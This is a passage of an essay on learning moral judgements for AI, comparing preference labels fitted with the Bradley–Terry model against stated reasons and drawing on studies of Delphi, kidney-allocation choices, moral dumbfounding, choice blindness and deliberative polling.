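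According to Fraser and colleagues, the Delphi team responded to early criticism by labelling the demo more clearly as research, updating the model to stop racist and sexist answers, and publishing a follow-up article. The demo had received more than four million queries by the time of a later version of Jiang and colleagues' original paper. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues say that they release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgements, and that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on people's everyday decisions. They leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor might one day give moral advice.

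They do not think moral disagreement makes the project hopeless. Evidence from law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy points to important similarities between moral systems, and they think machines might learn what is widely shared. Rawls had a similar hope. He thought that a successful explication would express whatever was constant in competent people's judgements, and that the only way to show that one existed was to produce it. But when crowdworkers agree about short descriptions, it may be because the descriptions contain so little. Most people will say that breaking a promise is wrong, but many of them would want to hear about the injured friend before saying so to Dana.

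## What preference labels leave out and reasons supply

The crowdworkers behind Delphi gave moral verdicts on very short descriptions. Much of the human feedback that developers use to tune chatbots contains even less information, because it consists only of preference labels. How much a model loses by learning from these labels depends on how developers use them.

### How choices become a score

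The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives every option a score r, and sets the chance that a rater prefers option a to option b at

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))).

The chance is one half when the two scores are equal and about 88 per cent when a leads by 2. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on their pleasant and unpleasant scenarios with a loss equal to minus the logarithm of this probability. Minimising that loss means finding the scores that make people's actual rankings most probable.

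Suppose 100 raters compare a reply that tells Dana to keep her promise with one that tells her to enjoy the concert, and 60 choose the promise reply. The total loss is smallest when the formula gives a probability of 0.6, which requires a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, between the scores. Only the gaps affect predictions, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Gaps also add up, so if the concert reply scores 0.41 higher than an evasive reply, the model predicts that 69 per cent of raters would prefer the promise reply to the evasive one, even if nobody has compared them. This lets developers rank far more options than raters could compare directly.

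The model assumes that all raters share one ranking and depart from it by chance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider family of models, known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of choosing an option rises exponentially with its expected utility, and a parameter β sets how reliably people choose the better one. Under this assumption, the model treats the choices of the 40 raters who picked the concert reply as noise. But the gap is 0.41 whether all 100 raters feel torn or 60 are firmly on one side and 40 firmly on the other.

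A single ranking also cannot contain a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of raters compare an honest reply, a kind reply and a practical one. The first group ranks them honest, kind, practical. The second ranks them kind, practical, honest, and the third ranks them practical, honest, kind. Two thirds of raters then prefer honest to kind, two thirds prefer kind to practical, and two thirds prefer practical to honest. Each rater is consistent, but no single set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. The best fit gives the three replies equal scores and so predicts an even split in every comparison.

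Some raters may have no ranking of the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between life in a democratic country with a risk of severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. Someone may find neither option better, but not find them equally good either. If a rater has to click on one anyway, the label looks the same as one that records a real preference.

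Promises pose a more technical problem for many systems that learn from rewards, because the reward depends only on the present state and the action taken in it. Cancelling on the sister breaks a promise only because of what Dana said earlier, so designers have to include that history in the description of the state before a reward can reflect it. The problem is smaller for chatbots because their reward models usually score a whole conversation.

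In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied the Bradley–Terry model to moral choices by a simulated car facing an unavoidable collision. Two raters with no training in ethical theory picked the more ethical drive from each pair of simulated drives. The trained agent followed a rule of minimising pedestrian casualties in only 42.5 per cent of the 40 test scenarios. In about half of the scenarios it instead chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had rewarded.

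The team suggests that the raters were biased against actively redirecting harm. But the raters may equally have believed that people who ride in a car accept its risks, a moral view that a designer might want to keep. Two raters are too few to represent the public, and without their reasons it isn't clear what these two thought.

### The same labels from different reasons

Preference labels can hide differences in people's reasons. For example, two groups of 100 people might judge a case in which someone breaks a promise and a friend gets hurt as a result. In each group, 60 people call the act wrong. In the mixed group, 30 of them object to the broken promise and 30 to the harm, while in the harm group all 60 object to the harm.

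If a developer asks everyone to choose between a reply that condemns the act and a reply that excuses it, both groups produce 60 choices against 40, and the same score gap of 0.41. The labels are identical. But the reasons lead to different predictions about two simpler cases:

| Case | People in the mixed group who would call it wrong | People in the harm group who would call it wrong |
|---|---|---|
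| A broken promise that hurts a friend | 60 | 60 |
| A broken promise that hurts nobody | 30 | 0 |
| The same harm without a promise | 30 | 60 |

No method that uses only the original labels can predict both groups correctly, because it would have to make different predictions from the same data.

These predictions assume that each person's stated reason was their only one, and that the 40 people who excused the original act would also excuse the simpler ones. The first assumption is doubtful, because someone who mentions the harm may also mind the broken promise but write down only what seemed worse. If 20 people in the harm group are like this, they will condemn the harmless broken promise, where the table predicts that none of them will. A researcher who wants to make such predictions should ask people for every reason that would have been enough by itself to condemn the act.

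The researcher could also ask both groups about the simpler cases, which would be more reliable. That works well with two features, because a promise and a harm can be present or absent in only four combinations. But ten features have 1,024 combinations, and researchers rarely know the features of real quarrels in advance.

### Preference as a thin concept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a more general version of this argument about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. They call the field's dominant approach "preferentist". It treats preferences as an adequate representation of values, rationality as the satisfaction of preferences, and alignment as matching or aggregating what people prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 alignment papers, found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

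The objection is that a preference only puts two options in order, so the same label may record a habit of choosing, a liking, or a judgement that one option is better all things considered. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly criticises methods that treat all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Those reasons usually involve thick concepts, such as honesty or helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate an act. In their proposed model, a person evaluates the options under each concept separately, weighs the evaluations against one another as far as possible, and then decides. Someone judging Dana might rate the cancellation as disloyal but understandable, give more weight to the disloyalty, and blame her, but a preference label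 would record only the decision to blame her.

A defender of preferences can reply that a score may depend on anything, so developers can simply add concepts such as honesty and promises as features. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this, but argue that a single score still assumes that people can always trade one value against another, and leaves out their justification for the trade. They also think that many moral concepts are too complex to be features. For example, judging whether everyone could act in a certain way requires imagining what would happen if they did. Their point about trade-offs seems stronger, since they accept that language models can already approximate the meaning of many evaluative words.

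They also accept that learning a reward from preferences can be appropriate in narrow contexts such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh quality against cost. But they exclude sharp moral dilemmas from this concession, so it does little to support using the method to train a model on moral judgements.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferentism but disagrees about what is wrong with it. The deeper problem, it argues, is that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often cause social dysfunction, however fully they are described. It also doubts Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' remedy, which is to have everyone affected by an AI system negotiate standards for its social role and then align the system with those standards. If the negotiators hold unacceptable values, the procedure may endorse them.

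A judgement in a moral corpus can be bad even when its reasons are fully stated. For example, a commenter might condemn a couple because of their race and admit it. But a researcher who reads the comment can at least see the prejudice.

### Three claims for reasons

The case for collecting reasons along with verdicts comes down to three claims:

1. Reasons show which features of a case the judge responded to.
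2. Reasons expose factual mistakes and partiality.
3. Reasons allow other people, or a model, to extend the judgement to new cases.

An obvious objection to the claim about features is that people may invent reasons after the fact. This problem is large enough to need its own treatment, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that reasons can justify what people do even if they don't cause it. A system meant to act on justified grounds can therefore still use reasons as justifications.

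It may also be unnecessary to ask. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people online two fictional patients and asked who should receive the only available kidney. They then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which a patient's score is a weighted sum of features, so that

r_A − r_B = Σ β_j (x_jA − x_jB),

where x_jA is patient A's value on feature j, such as years on the waiting list, and β_j is the weight that a participant gives to it. With enough varied choices, the weights indicate what mattered to each person, although nobody has given a reason.

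Inferring weights from people's choices is a serious alternative to asking for their reasons, but it works only for features that researchers have thought of and varied. Even then, the weights can mislead. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about who should receive a transplant, in which one participant used the hours a patient could work afterwards as a proxy for quality of life. A model that put weight on working hours would rank a healthy retired patient lower than this participant would. The participant's explanation reveals the mistake, whereas further choices would reveal it only if researchers thought to include quality of life as a feature.

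Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, compared the two methods directly. They asked participants in a larger kidney study to rate how much each feature had influenced them, then compared the ratings with each feature's importance in a model of their choices. The mismatch was largest among people whose answers were most stable, who seem to have relied on a few features but reported more. The difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05) and did not appear in participants' rankings of the features or in their written explanations, so it is only weak evidence that people over-report.

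Stated reasons can reveal mistakes and partiality that a verdict does not show. A commenter might clear Dana because "her sister could have used a kennel", although the post says that the sister could not find one in time. Another might write that their own sister does this constantly, which suggests partiality.

However, a biased judge can give a respectable reason. Someone who dislikes Dana for being young and carefree may write only that promises matter. Reasons can therefore reveal faults in a judgement but cannot show that it has none, and a researcher who discards every comment with a visible bias will tend to exclude candid people and keep guarded ones. A factual mistake in a stated reason may also have had no effect on the verdict. Reasons are still useful because they help researchers find some of the faults.

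Stated reasons are usually incomplete, which is a problem for the claim about new cases. A reader can't tell from "She promised" whether the commenter thinks Dana could rightly have cancelled to take an injured friend to hospital. Two people can both give this reason and disagree about the hospital. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' terms, the comment records an evaluation but not how the commenter weighed it against other evaluations.

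Labels can support predictions too. Models that Boerstler and colleagues trained on participants' kidney choices were right 91 per cent of the time on average in one study and 89 per cent in another. But every case in those studies combined the same four or five features. Reasons are more useful when a new case contains a feature the old ones lacked. They narrow the range of plausible verdicts even when they don't determine the verdict.

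### The defence of labels

Labels are cheaper to collect than reasons and easier to compare. A rater can choose between two replies with a click, whereas a reason takes longer to write, and somebody then has to interpret it. With labels, a researcher can calculate how often two people, or a person and a model, gave the same answer, and repeat the calculation for any other model. Comparing reasons requires a list of categories and a decision about what counts as the same reason.

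Labels may also be less influenced by eloquence. Each rater's choice counts once, however well the rater writes. In a corpus of reasons, fluent writers contribute more text, and a model may learn to favour arguments that sound good. This defence of labels is convincing when raters judge conduct directly, but much weaker when they choose between two pieces of writing, such as chatbot replies or AITA comments, because they may prefer the better-written one for its style.

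Researchers can collect reasons without giving up labels. If a corpus stores each verdict and its reason in separate fields, the labels remain comparable, and researchers can ignore the reasons when counting. Collecting reasons still costs more, so it may be sensible to do so for only some cases, particularly those that divide people.

### Asking the same people again

A label is also less useful if the same person would choose differently next week. Boerstler and colleagues tested for such changes by repeating six kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed the order of the patients and features to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second.

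When nearly everyone agreed about a case, individuals gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time. In the four cases that really divided people, they gave a different answer 10 to 14 per cent of the time, though the paper's abstract says 10 to 18 per cent. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to a repeated case at least once.

In the second study, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice (an average of 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in one case), so carelessness doesn't seem to explain those answers. People changed their answers most often when the fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that these were close calls. Rawls would have set most of them aside, since he required the judge to feel certain. But developers need close calls, because they show most precisely where a person's choice switches from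 one option to the other.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. Models from different sessions of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than models of different people, which agreed about 74 per cent of the time. Part of the disagreement comes from the method, since even simulated participants who followed a fixed rule produced models that agreed only 88 per cent of the time.

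Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Depending on the case, answers changed between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. One kind of model also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and decision patterns were both unstable than for people whose answers and decision patterns were both stable.

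Some participants relied more and more on a single feature as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should probably ignore the later answers, or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case the later answers are better. The choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and ask for data on people's reasoning. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise argues that it is hard to tell moral progress in a society from arbitrary change using models of preferences, because these models do not represent the reasoning behind the change.

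This is perhaps the best practical argument for collecting reasons, but asking for them can change the answer. In the kidney interviews, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it, two of them when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependents should count. Neither of the repeated surveys tested whether people's reasons are more stable than their choices.

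### Reason agreement between people and models

If labels hide differences in reasons, a model might match people's verdicts while giving quite different reasons for them. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested this on 500 items from the ETHICS dataset, 100 from each of its five subsets. They picked items that seemed to depend on moral considerations and dropped those that a reader could answer from general knowledge or wording alone. Three people from a pool of five annotated each item, and the majority label served as the reference answer.

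Seven language models answered the same questions. Three were leading commercial models, since superseded: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The other four were smaller open models, two from the Gemma family and two from GaMS, a Slovene-centred family based on Gemma.

In three of the subsets, both people and models gave reasons from fixed lists. When they judged an everyday action wrong, they selected one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect, which the team adapted from the philosophers Robert Audi and W. D. Ross. For excuses, they also chose whether the excuse was impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. For claims about justice, they mostly chose between categories such as "deserved" and "not deserved". Reasons in the other two subsets were free text, which the team did not analyse.

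The commercial models matched the majority label on 88.3 to 88.9 per cent of items, and the open models on 78.5 to 85.9 per cent. Two human annotators agreed 88.1 per cent of the time. To compare selections of principles, the team used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles both judges selected divided by the number at least one selected. If one judge picks harm and respect and another picks harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is one third.

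| What the judges gave | Two humans | A human and a model | Two commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict (label agreement) | 0.881 | 0.785 to 0.889, against the majority label | 0.912 |
| Principles for everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles for excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Status of an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason about justice (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

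Agreement between models and humans falls from 0.88 on labels to 0.35 or 0.24 on principles, but most of this fall is not evidence that models reach human verdicts for different reasons. Human annotators also agreed far more on labels than on principles, where their overlap with one another was only 0.420 for everyday wrongs and 0.265 for excuses. Some of the fall comes from the measure. Two judges answering a yes/no question will agree about half the time by guessing, but if one judge picks a single principle and the other picks that principle plus one more, their overlap is only half. Measured against the overlap among humans, the models' gaps are modest, at 0.350 against 0.420 for everyday wrongs and 0.235 against 0.265 for excuses.

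The chance-corrected figures for labels are 0.849 to 0.857 for the commercial models and 0.755 for the humans, but they are not comparable because they evidently use different baselines. Working backwards, the models' figures imply that chance alone would produce about 22 per cent agreement, and the human figure implies about 51 per cent.

Better evidence comes from the overall pattern of reasons. For each group, Machidon and colleagues calculated the share of all selections that went to each category, and then averaged the absolute differences from the human shares:

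Deviation = (1/n) Σ |P_G(r) − P_H(r)|,

where n is the number of categories, and P_G(r) and P_H(r) are the shares of category r among the group's and the humans' selections. In the promise-and-harm example, half of the mixed group's reasons concern the promise and half the harm, while all of the harm group's reasons concern the harm. With only those two categories, the deviation is (0.5 + 0.5)/2, or 0.5. If the form listed all ten principles and nobody used the other eight, it would be 0.1, so scores from forms of different lengths are not comparable. The measure can also miss disagreements about particular cases. If one judge cites harm in case A and a promise in case B, and another does the reverse, their deviation is zero although they never gave the same reason.

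The models and people differed consistently in the principles they cited. For everyday wrongs, both cited harm most often, but respect accounted for 25.7 per cent of the commercial models' selections and 18.4 per cent of the humans'. People cited truthfulness and promises more often than the models did. Promise-keeping was also people's most common principle for excuses, at 26.9 per cent, and the models used it much less. In the promise-and-harm example, a model that underrates promises would give the wrong judgement in exactly the cases where no harm follows. Label agreement was a poor guide to these differences. Claude and Gemini had almost the same label agreement, but Gemini's reasons deviated substantially more from the human pattern.

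The human pattern may not hold more widely, because the five annotators share a broadly Central European background and another five people might have given promises less prominence. The items were hand-picked, and each model received a single set of instructions. Machidon and colleagues also stress that a model's stated reasons are not evidence of what produced its verdict. The form asked for principles only when someone judged an everyday action wrong, so it recorded no reasons for finding such an action acceptable.

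People and models differed most in how they classified excuses. People most often chose "irrelevant", with 37.9 per cent of selections, whereas "morally wrong" made up 57.0 per cent of the commercial models' selections and 55.8 per cent of the open models'. In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

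If the driver had borrowed the car from a friend, the excuse would be just as irrelevant to the toll, so those two people should still reject it, but there would be no theft to condemn. If the models rejected the original excuse because of the theft, they might accept this one. They might instead have identified the theft as irrelevant but ranked its wrongness as more important to mark, since the form allowed only one choice. Testing the models on the borrowed-car version would help to show which explanation is right.

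## Whether stated reasons are genuine and whether giving them improves judgement

Machidon and colleagues warn that a language model's stated reasons are not evidence of what produced its verdict. Psychologists have long had the same worry about the reasons people give.

Suppose a commenter blames Dana and writes that her sister was relying on her. The sister's reliance may have caused the verdict, and it may justify the verdict. Having to write a reason may also have changed the verdict, for better or worse. Each of these could be true or false regardless of the others. For example, the commenter could have blamed Dana out of annoyance that she preferred a concert to her family, and still have given a good reason to blame her.

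### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) provide the best-known evidence that stated reasons do not cause verdicts in *Moral dumbfounding*. They interviewed about 30 University of Virginia students about several stories. In one, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. If a student called this wrong, the interviewer argued back using details of the story. The interviewer reminded students who mentioned inbreeding that the siblings had used contraception, and reminded those who mentioned emotional damage that the siblings felt closer.

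The share of students who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent by the end, so about two thirds still disapproved. During the discussion, 23 students said they thought it was wrong but could not explain why. Only two said this about a comparison story, in which a man steals a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly keeping a moral judgement, with some puzzlement, after running out of reasons for it.

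Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, used the finding to support his social intuitionist model, in which moral verdicts usually arrive as quick feelings and the reasoning comes later. Sommers (2005), introducing an interview with Haidt, explains that the reasoning serves to convince other people, and ourselves, that we are right. If so, an AITA comment shows how the commenter defends a verdict but reveals little about what led to it.

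*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) disputes the conclusion of the dumbfounding study, which never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students still had reasons but had stopped stating them. In the story, nobody comes to harm, but readers need not believe that. When Royzman and colleagues asked 24 students how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, the average answer was about 25 out of 100.

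They then ran a similar interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved of the siblings' behaviour. The interviewer told 19 of the 21 to assume that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they picked from a list fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen students at some point endorsed the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. These students appeared dumbfounded, but none of the 21 believed, even then, that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of those asked said that they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible.

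In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove even by their own standards. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings. In interviews, one said he had only meant to report the prevailing norm, another withdrew her verdict and a third gave up the principle. The fourth kept both his principle and his verdict, so the researchers estimated the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or about 2 per cent. This may understate the rate, because the 53 include students who approved of the act and had nothing to defend, but four people are too few to support a better estimate.

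In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that dumbfounding was much more common. In their online survey, participants judged a story, read three counterarguments and then chose between "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". Across four stories, 21 of 42 students in China and 89 of 181 people in India chose the second answer at least once. Rates for single stories were lower, ranging in the Indian sample from 11 per cent for the stolen drug to 26 per cent for pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, so dumbfounding isn't confined to sexual taboos.

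Another sample, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, judged a man who promised his dying mother he would visit her grave every week and then did not. Sixty-six people still called this wrong at the end, and 22 of them said they could not think of a reason. Some may have said this to avoid typing one, since participants who claimed to have a reason had to write it on the next page. The counterarguments could also have discouraged people from repeating reasons they still believed, which was Royzman's original complaint. The true rate is probably between the two teams' estimates.

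Even if Royzman and colleagues are right that people nearly always have reasons for their moral judgements, the reasons may come after the judgements. The researchers acknowledge evidence that people who find an act wrong are quick to infer that it is harmful. A student's sincere belief that the siblings would suffer may therefore result from having judged the act wrong.

### Principles that people follow without stating them

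Some reasons seem easier to state than others. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three principles about harm. They gave people pairs of cases that differed in one respect and asked those who judged the two differently to explain why.

People tended to judge harm caused by an action as worse than the same harm caused by a failure to act, and most could state this principle. They also tended to judge harm as worse when it involved touching the victim, and they could usually state that principle too. But few could state the principle that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. For example, many people think it is worse to stop a runaway trolley with a man's body than to steer it into a heavy object with a man standing in front of it, although the man dies either way.

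The review *Moral judgment as information processing* reports that a majority of people were dumbfounded on only one of the three principles, and that as few as 19 per cent were elsewhere. It argues that the role of intuition may be overstated because most of the stories used to test Haidt's model involve disgust, which people find harder to justify than anger.

Counting the reasons in a corpus is an unreliable way to learn moral principles. A count would find many appeals to the difference between action and omission but very few to the difference between means and side effects, although both affect people's verdicts. Researchers can still detect the rarely stated principle by comparing verdicts on paired cases.

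### Arguing for the opposite view

A study using a magic trick provides stronger evidence that people can give reasons that did not cause their answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people judged general principles, and others judged topical issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

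The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to it and exposed reversed versions of some statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that e-mail surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

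Participants failed to notice more than half of the reversals, even though the researchers gave credit for noticing to anyone who later claimed to have felt that something was wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. To check this, three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. Their estimates of each speaker's position matched the reversed ratings at least as well as the unaltered ones (correlations of 0.71 and 0.59).

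Lack of a real opinion partly explains why people failed to correct the reversed statements, since participants noticed more reversals when they had agreed or disagreed strongly. But they still missed 31 per cent of reversals of the most extreme ratings, and people who described their moral opinions as strong noticed no more reversals than others. Politically active participants noticed more reversals on topical issues than on general principles, so familiarity with the arguments may help.

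The result is also awkward for Haidt. Hall and colleagues point out that if people judge by gut feeling, the reversed statement should have felt wrong to them. They conclude that argument may play a larger part in moral judgement than intuitionists allow. People who accepted a reversal might have been recalling considerations they already found plausible, since most people can see some merit in both sides of the surveillance debate.

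Choice blindness, as psychologists call this failure to notice, also depends heavily on the procedure. In *Depolarizing American voters*, a later study of political attitudes, participants corrected 12 per cent of the reversals in one experiment and 41 per cent in another. The paper suggests that people trusted their own handwritten answers because paper surveys do not normally change, so the only other explanation seemed to be that they had made an honest mistake. AITA commenters, by contrast, are explaining verdicts that nobody has tampered with. The experiments show that a fluent and sincere argument is weak evidence of what caused a verdict, but they do not show how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

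### When a reason can justify a verdict it did not cause

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons can justify what people do without causing it, which is correct but incomplete. Dana's sister was relying on her regardless of what the commenter was thinking. If reliance makes a broken promise worse, it does so even if the commenter thought of it only after deciding. A reader can check in the post that the sister was relying on Dana, and consider whether that matters, without knowing anything about the commenter's psychology.

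This is enough to keep the data useful to someone collecting considerations. A philosopher looking for principles, or a developer who wants a system to mention what people might object to, needs relevant points about a case. It makes no difference to them if a commenter who wrote "her sister had already paid for the trip" simply disliked Dana. It also doesn't matter much if some commenters could have argued the other side just as well, because a list of considerations should include both sides.

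However, people may cite a consideration often because it is easy to put into words, rather than because it weighs heavily with them. Many reasons are also too vague to assess. Asked why they disapproved of Julie and Mark, 20 of the 53 students in Royzman's third study gave answers such as "Incest is fundamentally wrong". Haidt's team treats such answers as signs of dumbfounding, whereas Royzman and colleagues treat them as abbreviated appeals to a rule. In Royzman's interviews, all six students who had offered a bare declaration could expand it when asked. Asking a follow-up question would therefore improve a corpus by adding detail that later filtering cannot supply.

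The reply does not help with predicting the same person's next verdict, because that requires knowing what caused the first one. Suppose 100 commenters blame Dana and all give the same relevant and accurate reason, that her sister was relying on her. Seventy were responding to this, but the other 30 were responding to Dana's choice of a concert over her family. If Dana still goes to the concert but her sister has a second dog-sitter ready, a model that relies on the stated reasons will predict that nobody blames Dana, but 30 people will. If Dana instead cancels to cover a shift at work and her sister has nobody else, the model will predict that all 100 blame her, but only 70 will.

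Developers who want to predict verdicts should therefore test whether stated reasons help. They could ask people to judge a case and give their reasons, ask the same people to judge changed versions of the case, and compare predictions of those later verdicts made with and without the reasons. If the reasons improve the predictions, they contain information about how people will judge, even if people have only partial insight into their own minds.

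### Whether giving reasons improves a verdict

Asking for reasons might also be worthwhile because it makes people judge better. It can certainly affect what they think. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) summarises earlier experiments in which people explained a choice they had not made and then came to like that option more. But we need some standard of a good verdict before we can call a change an improvement.

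Studies of taste suggest that analysing one's reasons can make judgement worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked students to rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of trained tasters. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the tasters than students who did not. In a related experiment by Wilson and colleagues (1993), students chose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons chose different kinds of poster from the others and were less satisfied with them several weeks later. This is probably because people give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words.

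It is unclear how far this applies to morality. People don't have to explain why they like a jam, but someone who blames Dana arguably ought to be able to say what she did wrong. Still, the same mechanism could distort moral verdicts. "She made a promise" is easier to write than an account of how the sisters have treated each other for years, so asking for reasons might push people towards simple rules.

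Studies of moral dilemmas more often find that reasons change very little. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a dilemma, saw reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option or for both, and then chose again. People who saw only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was small and most people in every group kept their first decision. Participants also rated the reasons on their own side as better.

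McHugh and colleagues collected ratings before and after presenting counterarguments, and for most stories the two sets were similar. The main exception was the broken promise to the dying mother, which 75 people called wrong before the counterarguments and 47 afterwards. Few participants had started with a strong view of it, so arguments may work best where people are undecided. These results don't show whether the final verdicts were better. People who resisted the arguments could have been biased, or they could have already considered the matter properly.

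Accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, has more promising effects, but only under certain conditions. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments and concludes that people think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they said. A form that asks for a verdict and then a reason therefore has the order wrong, and it would be better to tell people in advance that they will have to explain their answer to someone who has heard both sides.

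Discussion can improve answers to factual questions. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of more than 5,000 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had groups of five agree on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first guesses. Answers to moral questions can't be checked against a measurement in this way. Group discussion can also make people more extreme. When Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together groups of like-minded people in Colorado to discuss political questions, liberal groups became more liberal and conservative groups more conservative.

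Deliberative polls try to prevent this. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public, supply balanced briefing papers and run moderated discussions in mixed groups. The groups can question experts on different sides, and participants answer the same questions privately before and after. In a study by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), more than 500 American voters discussed five national issues over a long weekend. Their policy views became considerably less polarised than those of a control group that answered the questions but didn't take part. Less polarisation doesn't prove better judgement, but the participants had at least heard opposing arguments.

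A deliberative poll comes closest of these procedures to an independent measure of considered judgement. It includes a careful inquiry into the facts and a hearing for everyone concerned, both of which Rawls required and AITA lacks. It also identifies the better-placed judges by the process they went through, not by how well they write. A cheaper second choice would be to tell people, before they decide, that they will have to justify their judgement to an unknown audience. The standards used in the jam and poster studies do not carry over to morality, and simply showing people reasons provides no standard.

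Testing whether people notice that their answers have been reversed might be a modest extra check. Hall and colleagues consider using this as a decisive test of whether someone holds an attitude, but worry that it would disqualify most survey data. It tests how firmly people hold a view, which is relevant, although people can also hold prejudices very firmly. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, suggest that public intuitions could serve as "settled" inputs to a collective version of reflective equilibrium. Researchers may first need to check, they add, that the intuitions are robust, for example against irrelevant changes in wording.

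A deliberative measure would also allow researchers to compare preference labels with judgements that include reasons. They could randomly assign people to judge a set of everyday conflicts with or without giving reasons. A separate sample would deliberate about the same conflicts after hearing from both parties. If the verdicts given with reasons were closer to the deliberated ones than the bare verdicts were, asking for reasons would have improved judgement. If they were no closer, reading the reasons might still help researchers decide which verdicts to trust, even though giving them had not improved judgement.

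### Reasons written for an audience that votes

AITA commenters explain themselves to an audience, but not under the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. They can see which comments are already popular, so they have a good idea of what readers think. Many have probably made up their minds before they start writing. The forum also gives them an incentive to please readers. According to *Morality in the mundane*, it awards commenters a badge showing how often their comment has become the most upvoted in a thread.

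A commenter who wants votes will choose the reason that readers are most likely to approve of, which may not be the one that moved the commenter. This would be a problem even if each commenter reached a verdict alone. Votes can also make comments depend on one another, and readers may favour people like themselves. But readers can also catch mistakes. If someone writes that the sister could have used a kennel, another reader may point out that she tried. Public reasons may therefore be less candid than private ones but more accurate about the facts of the post.

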